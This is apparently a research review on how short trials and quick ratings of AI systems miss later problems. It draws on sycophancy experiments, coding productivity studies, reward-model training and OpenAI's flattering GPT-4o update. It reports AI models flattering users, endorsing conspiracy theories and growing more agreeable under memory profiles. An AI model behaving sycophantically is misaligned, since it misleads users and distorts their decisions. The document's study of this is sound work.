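Telling some people the correct answer before they rate an AI's answer would be the cleanest way to find out what a quick rating misses. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered such a trial for May 2026. They planned to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions and rate AI answers that were either right or wrong and either agreed or disagreed with their own. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. The difference between the groups would measure how much people reward agreement only because they don't know the AI's answer is wrong. No results have appeared yet.

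So far, votes on single answers give good support to the claim that people act on the traits a short trial reveals. Length, formatting, citations and approval all raise ratings, in several countries and with different methods. Votes give weaker support to the claim that a short trial conceals traits people would care about, because it is hard to tell voters who overlook an error from voters who don't mind it. The best evidence for this second claim is the finding on irrelevant citations.

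More capable models still win more often in every arena where votes were compared with benchmarks, and large errors lose far more votes than good formatting gains. But Arena voters pay nothing and have no reason to imagine relying on the winner for a year, so they may be less careful than someone choosing an assistant for work.

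## Do people judge an AI differently after weeks of use?

People who vote on a single answer judge it before relying on it. If later experience regularly changed their minds, models that impress people briefly and then let them down would lose their advantage. People may change their minds because they see the consequences of an answer, they get used to the model, their standards rise or the service changes, but not all of these reasons would lead them to a more reliable model.

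### When consequences arrive

For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, that asks people to rate the same AI conversation twice. The first request appears right after a conversation about one of nine subjects, such as travel, shopping or homework. The second appears when the user opens an email on the same subject that shares enough words with the conversation. Someone who asked for help with a trip might see it when they open the booking confirmation.

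Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, more than two thirds of them about homework. Participants rated 71 of the conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. The table shows how their ratings changed on a five-point scale.

| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
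| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

About four in five revisions made the verdict less favourable, and participants explained some of them in interviews. An estate agent had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed colleagues about it. One of them pointed out that the policy no longer applied. As with the physiotherapist's invented reference, it took another person to expose the mistake. Checking could also improve a verdict. A teaching assistant raised two ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

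These results fit the idea that first impressions are too generous, but eight people provide only weak evidence. Trust was the only rating that changed significantly, and only barely (p = 0.045). Even if no rating had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result 23% of the time. The clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, which would be very strong evidence if they came from 29 people. But the reported p-value is 0.068, which is what the test gives when four people all change in the same direction, so the analysis probably compared people rather than conversations.

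The study also had no comparison group. A first rating of five out of five can't go up, so ratings might have fallen even if nothing had happened in between. An email on the same subject doesn't show that the user acted on the advice. The questions may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her notice how often the AI affirmed her. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the study as a test of the method, and a larger version with a comparison group could show how much consequences matter.

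*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers far more people but doesn't include repeated ratings. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations on the company's Claude.ai service, using software that summarises patterns without displaying individual chats. They looked for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

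In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another 50 or so, users had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and many seemed to have acted on them, such as by ending relationships. Some lost money or became isolated, but most still believed the theories.

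Bad consequences therefore don't correct a user's verdict on the AI unless the user connects them with its advice. That connection is easy to make when a message gets an angry reply within minutes, but someone who believes in a conspiracy may take the same reply as proof of it. The comparison has limits, because the software could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Some users who kept believing may have changed their minds later without telling the AI.

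Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Immediate ratings therefore did not reveal the problem, although the researchers note that some people may want to hand over their decisions.

### When people get used to the model

People might enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. If so, the preference for approving advice that Cheng and colleagues found in a single sitting would fade over time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using a sample chosen to resemble the US adult population.

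The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The topics were unwise things the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that approval could do harm. All three versions used GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views and the challenging one questioned them. For the neutral version, a second step removed any approving language from the replies.

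Users of the sycophantic AI continued to like it. Throughout the three weeks, they found the conversations more helpful than users of the other two versions did, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. They also felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group, although the AI kept no memory of earlier sessions. Other ratings, such as mood and certainty, stayed level or fell slightly.

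In the weekly surveys, users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. They were also closer to being as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends or family, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. These differences are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, but neither suggests that people were growing wary of the AI.

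The neutral group fills a gap in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared approval only with disapproval. People also liked approval more than neutrality. However, ordinary chatbots already flatter their users somewhat, so removing all approving language made the neutral version less flattering than most products. The results are compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that users didn't enjoy more flattery than usual.

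Three weeks may also be too short for people to notice the harm from bad advice. Someone who ended a friendship in the first week may not miss it until months later. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people would have chosen to leave the sycophantic AI, because participants could not switch and earned a bonus for finishing. About 84% completed all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the three versions.

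In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with all three versions without knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who picked it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In this case, most people's choice after a short trial was a model with lasting appeal, though that appeal did not come from better advice.

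The appeal of an AI that acts like a friend does wear off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half talked about personal matters and half about UK policy. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, professed emotions and tried to build a friendship. They called the warmer versions relationship-seeking.

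After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. If those trends continued in a straight line, the lead would disappear after about eleven more sessions, but the experiment ended before then.

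Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. This is the best evidence that longer use corrects early judgements. A developer who compared models with and without this behaviour after one session would have seen a large difference in engagement, but most of that difference was gone a month later.

Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, differed little between the warm and cold versions, and this remained stable throughout the month. People could apparently enjoy a friendly manner without mistaking it for usefulness. That weakens the claim that immediate traits affect how people judge everything else in a trial. But participants were no better able to check the answers in the fourth week than in the first, so the stability of the ratings does not show that they were accurate.

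People may keep using an AI even as they enjoy it less. After the month, those who had used a relationship-seeking version were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Averaged over the month, they were also 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the AI's friendliness made no difference to their interest in companionship a month later. The researchers describe the daily users' results as a separation between liking an experience and wanting more of it. They classified 23% of these users as growing more attached while liking the AI less, and 45% as growing more attached while liking it more.

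The two long experiments had conflicting results on one point, how well understood people felt over time. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, this feeling grew over the weeks, but in the one by Kirk and colleagues it declined for every version of the AI, and fastest for the relationship-seeking ones. An AI's agreement may keep its appeal longer than its offers of friendship, because its claims of shared experience may become less convincing with repetition. The studies also used different models, topics and schedules, any of which could explain the difference.

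Repeated use may change opinions even when the AI has no special personality. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a model about their relationships once a day for five days. Some got a model that remembered previous sessions, some got one with a profile of them based on a questionnaire, and the rest got one that had no information about them. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. But every group completed the same number of sessions, so the researchers could not compare five days of use with one.

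*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a first encounter. In two of the experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a person's. But talking to the AI made participants more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had preferred a person.

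Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study of 981 people with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Daily conversations with AI shifted people's preferences from human support towards AI support, but only when the conversations became personal. A trial can therefore change what people want as well as show them what is on offer. The study compared AI with human support, so it doesn't show whether using one model first makes people less open to a rival model.

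### When standards rise

People may also become less satisfied with a model because they have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,260,967 Arena votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024, comparing models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

Voters' standards can rise without changing the ranking. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 7. If the voter accepts anything above 5, the second answer wins. If that threshold later rises to 8, the voter will choose "both are bad" for the same two answers, while still thinking the second is better. This fits what happened in 2024, when the ranking held steady even as "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

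The rise came both from voters who became stricter over time and from new voters who started with higher standards. Chen and colleagues followed about 24,500 voters, identified by network address, who voted over a period of at least a month. An individual voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter stricter in the next, so standards seem to have risen gradually.

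Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts changed the estimate only slightly, to 1.63 points, so harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. It also appeared when the analysis was limited to easy English questions, to particular types of model or to periods between changes to the website. Arena's public record doesn't include the text of the prompts, so some change in what people asked may have gone undetected.

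Meanwhile, the models on Arena improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes, across all models including new ones, was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, because users' expectations had risen too.

A user who is less happy with an assistant after six months may therefore have been right to choose it. Her dissatisfaction might push her towards a newer model, but not necessarily a more reliable one. If her opinion of two assistants has fallen equally, she still ranks them the same way, so a misleading first impression could survive.

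Rising standards would do more to correct first impressions if people were learning to spot errors. The votes don't show whether voters were examining answers more closely or only expecting better ones. But if they had become much better at noticing errors, the stronger model would probably have won more of the remaining contests, and in 2024 it did not. This evidence is only indirect, because "stronger" here means more successful with voters, so a model that appealed to them but made mistakes they missed would count as strong.

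Arena also differs from ordinary use because its voters meet dozens of unnamed models, while a subscriber who has worked with one assistant for months can learn its particular weaknesses. The steady ranking shows that the public's comparisons did not become more discerning over time, but it does not show that long-term users of one assistant fail to learn its weaknesses.

### When the service changes

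So far, the model has stayed the same while people's opinion of it changed. But a service can also change after the trial, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that compared two versions of ChatGPT's underlying model, released three months apart in 2023, and found that they handled several tasks differently. A user who thinks the answers have become worse usually can't tell whether the model changed or her own standards rose.

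How well a model works may also depend on who runs it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model so that other companies can offer it on their own computers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured such services in the last three months of 2025 for *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* and found that providers of the same model differed in speed, in how much text the model could take in at once and in what happened when a request failed. In one simulation, sending each request to a suitable provider raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% compared with using its developer's own service.

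A company that pilots a model through one provider and then buys it from another could therefore get a slower or less dependable service under the same name. Even a trait that is apparent immediately, such as speed, may differ after the purchase. The study did not test whether the answers were equally good.

Memory can change a model's behaviour after the trial even if the developer and provider change nothing. Many assistants store details from past conversations and use them in later answers, but they have few details to use on the first day. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, examined what happens once an assistant has information about its user. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, and the students made an average of 90 requests each.

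The researchers then gave each student's history to five models, either as the full conversations or as a short profile like one an assistant might keep in memory. They asked the models about ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The table shows the estimated changes in percentage points.

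| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile increased agreement much more than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the profile's contents. According to Zewe's account of the work from MIT, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, developers increasingly build such profiles into new models.

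Some models also became more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user. The share of sycophantic answers rose by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For these models, longer conversations may increase sycophancy whatever the topic. A trial made up of short, separate questions would miss this even if it lasted for weeks.

The result for GPT 5.1 shows that the increase is not inevitable. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The study is also small, and it limited answers to 75 words, which leaves little room for tactful criticism. An AI model judged whether each answer was sycophantic, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 81.5% of the cases they checked.

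Still, an assistant may be most candid on the first evening of use. The physiotherapist could ask for criticism of her leaflet, get some, and reasonably conclude that the assistant is willing to disagree with her. A month later, when its memory holds a profile of her interests and achievements, the same assistant might approve a similar draft.

A user might not mind, or even notice, if memory made an AI more agreeable. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, access to past conversations had no overall effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, although they could easily tell when it remembered them. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues, who ran a separate experiment, report whether memory made the model more agreeable. If it did, the change barely affected users' ratings of helpfulness, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have missed it.

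## Does quick success at work predict reliable results months later?

The evidence so far has mostly been about people's opinions of an AI. In software, researchers can also examine the work itself, when the AI delivers it and again months later.

### From running code to code worth keeping

Suppose a developer asks an AI to stop a booking program from accepting dates in the past. She enters yesterday's date, the program refuses it, and the fix appears to work. Automated tests are stricter because they run the code on many prepared inputs. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept and has to work with them afterwards, is usually stricter still. The maintainer might reject the fix because the form for changing a booking still accepts past dates, or because the new code repeats a check already in the program.

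METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass automated tests (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes by five models from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who had written each one. The models wrote these changes to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks with automated tests.

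The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so expert verdicts are noisy. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure. A model with a 34% approval rate, for example, would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores.

METR does not treat the gap as a limit on the models' ability, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer could respond to the maintainer's comments. The differences between models matter more to a buyer. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so a buyer who looked only at test results would have had almost no reason to prefer either. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

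Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around whether maintainers would accept a change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued that models can already write correct code, and that the open question is whether they can write good code. For the second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any of the "blocking" criteria scores zero. The other criteria add up to a weighted score, so a score of 45% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45% of the changes.

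The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. A request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists elsewhere, as in the booking program, and a thorough agent fixes both. The tasks are also larger, and every model scored lower than before.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
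| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The gap between the best and worst models in the table grew from 11 points to 28, so models that looked similar under the older criteria differ a lot in thoroughness or in how they handle larger tasks.

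FrontierCode comes closer to measuring long-term quality than ordinary tests do, but it still grades code when it is delivered. A maintainer who approves a change is predicting that it won't cause trouble later, and nobody has tracked these changes to check those predictions.

### How much time developers thought they had saved

A user can see how fast an AI answers, but not how much time it saves on a whole task, because she does the task only once. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how AI affects the time tasks take. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI.

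Most participants used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when they could. Each task took about two hours. Other developers typically reviewed the results, and participants included any revisions in their recorded time, so they couldn't gain speed by submitting careless work.

The developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. A developer who finished a task in two hours with AI would have believed that it saved her half an hour, when on average she would have finished about twenty minutes sooner without it. Each developer had completed about fifteen tasks before giving the second estimate, roughly half of them with AI, yet their opinion had barely changed.

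The slowdown result is now out of date. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and its results (METR, 2026) appear below beside those of the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

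Both later results are consistent with no time saved, but the true saving was probably larger than these figures. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have had to do some work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably put off more people.

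Still, developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

Newer models have made the gains easier to see. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because both groups used AI, the pilot measures the difference between the two models, not the benefit of using AI over working alone.

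METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

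The research institute Epoch AI looked at 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into its public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. It had AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each change unaided. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's accepted changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work.

Together, these results make it hard to doubt that recent models speed up some kinds of programming and research. But the measurements end when the program runs faster or the project accepts the change, so they provide little evidence about whether the work is still reliable months later.

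### The first months with Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) follows 806 open-source projects after they adopted Cursor. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, and the data run until August 2025. The study dates each adoption from the first Cursor settings file in the project's records.

Projects that adopt a new tool may already be busier or growing faster than others. For a fair comparison, the researchers used each project's age and past activity, including its monthly record over the previous six months, to estimate how likely it was to adopt Cursor. They matched each adopter with three projects that did not adopt Cursor but had a similar estimated likelihood and the same main programming language. Some were matched with several adopters, so the comparison group contained 1,380 distinct projects.

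They then compared how the two groups changed over time. If output grew among both adopters and similar projects, they attributed only the adopters' extra growth to Cursor. Before adoption, the two groups had followed similar trends.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | No clear change | Up 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, then no clear gain |
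| Lines of code added | +29% | Three to five times as many in the first month, with no clear gain after the second |
| Warnings from an automated code checker | +30% | Persisted after the gain in output had gone |
| Complexity of the code | +42% | Persisted after the gain in output had gone |

A company that ended its pilot after a month would have measured output at its peak. If it had assumed the gain would last, it would have expected far too much from a year's subscription. It could also have looked for signs of trouble with SonarQube, the automatic code scanner that He and colleagues used to measure warnings and complexity. These measures indicate how hard code will be to maintain, and a company can collect them before the code fails.

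Complicated code slows later work, but it explains only part of the lost speed. By the study's estimates, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the following month by about 22%, and complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel out the boost from Cursor. He and colleagues think many developers also became frustrated and used the tool less. In months when developers were still updating their Cursor settings, the projects continued to produce more code. The gain may therefore have faded partly because users changed their minds about Cursor, as the optimistic view of markets predicts.

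Cursor helped people write more code, which probably explains the rise in warnings, since larger programs produce more of them. Once the researchers accounted for the size of each program, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, although complexity was still about 9% higher.

The findings held up in several checks. They were weaker but still present among very active projects, and the effects on quality were stronger where the people who had set up Cursor did at least 80% of the work. But projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, and matching cannot remove every difference between those that did and those that didn't. The study also covers models that developers have since replaced. Its complexity measure was designed for code that people write and read, so the measure may matter less if AI does most of the maintenance.

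### Charts and correctness in finished reports

Data analysis poses a similar problem, because a client can read a report in minutes but would need much longer to check the calculations. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who submitted their own questions and data. Two AI agents each produced a full analysis, in reports averaging 13 pages, and the user chose between them before learning which models had done the work.

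When users gave reasons for their votes, 61% mentioned completeness, 48% accuracy, 32% better charts and 11% speed. Between otherwise similar reports, one with a standard deviation more figures would win about 63% of votes, and one with a standard deviation more tables would win about 61%. Extra words or pages gave no clear advantage of their own. Longer running times helped, although many users who stopped a slow run did so within ten minutes.

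Three AI judges then assessed 500 of the same pairs. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. In one case, a user preferred the report with stronger charts, but two judges preferred the other because it recognised that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. A client who missed that distinction might treat two medicines or products as interchangeable and discover the mistake much later.

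This suggests that good presentation can outweigh correctness, but 15 choices out of 37 are too few to distinguish from coin tosses. The judges also decided for themselves which report was more correct, so it isn't surprising that they usually preferred it. Nobody checked the reports against known answers or tracked the decisions users made with them.

### Writing, customer service and medicine

Most evidence from outside programming comes from assessing work when it is delivered. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six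 models met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capability. A high rank on that index therefore did not guarantee acceptable work, though both results come from one employer's tasks.

No study like the Cursor one seems to have compared people's first judgements of AI help in customer service or medicine with its results months later. Such a study could measure how often customers contact the company again about the same problem, or how often patients return with a condition that the first advice missed. The closest evidence on everyday advice is the two-week study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, which covered only eight people and relied on their own ratings.

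### How closely early and later quality agree

There is good reason to expect early and later quality to improve together, because a model that understands a program well should get a fix working sooner and leave fewer faults behind. In METR's study of maintainers, newer models generally did better both in tests and with the maintainers. Test scores may have risen about 10 percentage points a year faster, but the evidence is weak. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year and was highly uncertain.

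The eight models' rankings on the older version of FrontierCode and the newer, more demanding one have a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. Of the 28 pairs of models, all 19 that were more than three points apart on the older version kept their order on the newer one, while four of the nine closer pairs switched. The easier test was thus a good guide to large differences in ability and nearly useless for small ones. However, both versions assess newly written code, so this comparison doesn't test whether early results predict later ones.

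Agreement was weaker on DSArena. The researchers ranked the 12 models by users' votes and by the choices of each of three AI judges. The judges' rankings correlated with the users' ranking at 0.46, 0.54 and 0.64. The true agreement is probably somewhat higher, because rankings based on only 500 comparisons contain a lot of chance variation, which lowers the correlations. The judges' choices also approximate those of a more careful reader and don't measure what happened after someone used the report.

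Only the Cursor study measured results over months, and it found that early output did little to predict later quality. On average, the gain in output disappeared while the added complexity remained. After accounting for program size, He and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much code a project added in a month and its warnings or complexity.

None of these studies directly measures the correlation between the first verdict on a piece of AI work and the condition of that work months later. For now, the best evidence that early success predicts lasting quality comes from comparisons between clearly stronger and clearly weaker models. Early success is a much less dependable guide when buyers choose between models of similar ability, as they often do.

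## How do quick verdicts change the models that developers build?

A person who picks a model on a first impression mostly bears the risk herself. Her verdict affects other people when a developer uses it to train the next version or decide which version to launch.

### From a click to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

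People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. If people rate answers by choosing between two of them, the reward model gives each answer a score. Developers fit these scores to the choices much as Arena fits its ratings of whole models. The first answer's score minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that people prefer the first answer.

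A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. In the standard mathematical description of this training, training multiplies the odds of giving answer A instead of answer B by e^((s_A − s_B)/β), where s_A and s_B are the answers' scores and β limits how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. The gap between the scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would give the flattering one 88% of the time if β is 0.1, and 98% if β is 0.05, even though 45% of raters preferred the candid one.

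Other signals can prevent this if they carry enough weight relative to approval. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the total is correctness plus w times approval, the candid answer scores higher only while w is below 0.25. A developer who raised w from 0.2 to 0.3 would make the flattering answer score higher.

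Once OpenAI has a promising candidate, it runs its own tests and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version. The company compares the two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and how much people use them. Users' quick verdicts can count twice, first in training and then in the decision to launch. If users like a model for a bad reason, the A/B test is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the users in the test probably like the model for the same reason.

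### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

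Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests mostly gave good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines told its models to avoid it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the new version.

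The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and it finished about a day later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, it said that launching the update was the wrong decision.

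The developer's account is unusually direct evidence that quick verdicts can make a model worse, because the developer had access to its own training records and no obvious reason to blame itself falsely. But the update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed on their own.

### Return visits as a measure of success

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had also become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Engineers built many versions of the April update and kept the handful that did best in tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that one version, known internally as HH,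 stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

A return visit gives users more time to reconsider than a thumbs-up does, but they may come back because a chatbot makes them feel good, whether or not it is useful. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful, but in this case the sycophantic version did better on this measure. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, some people grew more attached to an AI while enjoying it less. Measuring behaviour over a longer period does not help much if the measure still reflects appeal instead of results.

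The two accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH praised users and prolonged conversations too readily. Three employees said the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had this warning before the launch and gave it less weight than the usage figures.

Users did correct the worst of the flattery. The most vocal complained at once, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Public examples like this may have made the flattery obvious to people who had not minded it in their own conversations.

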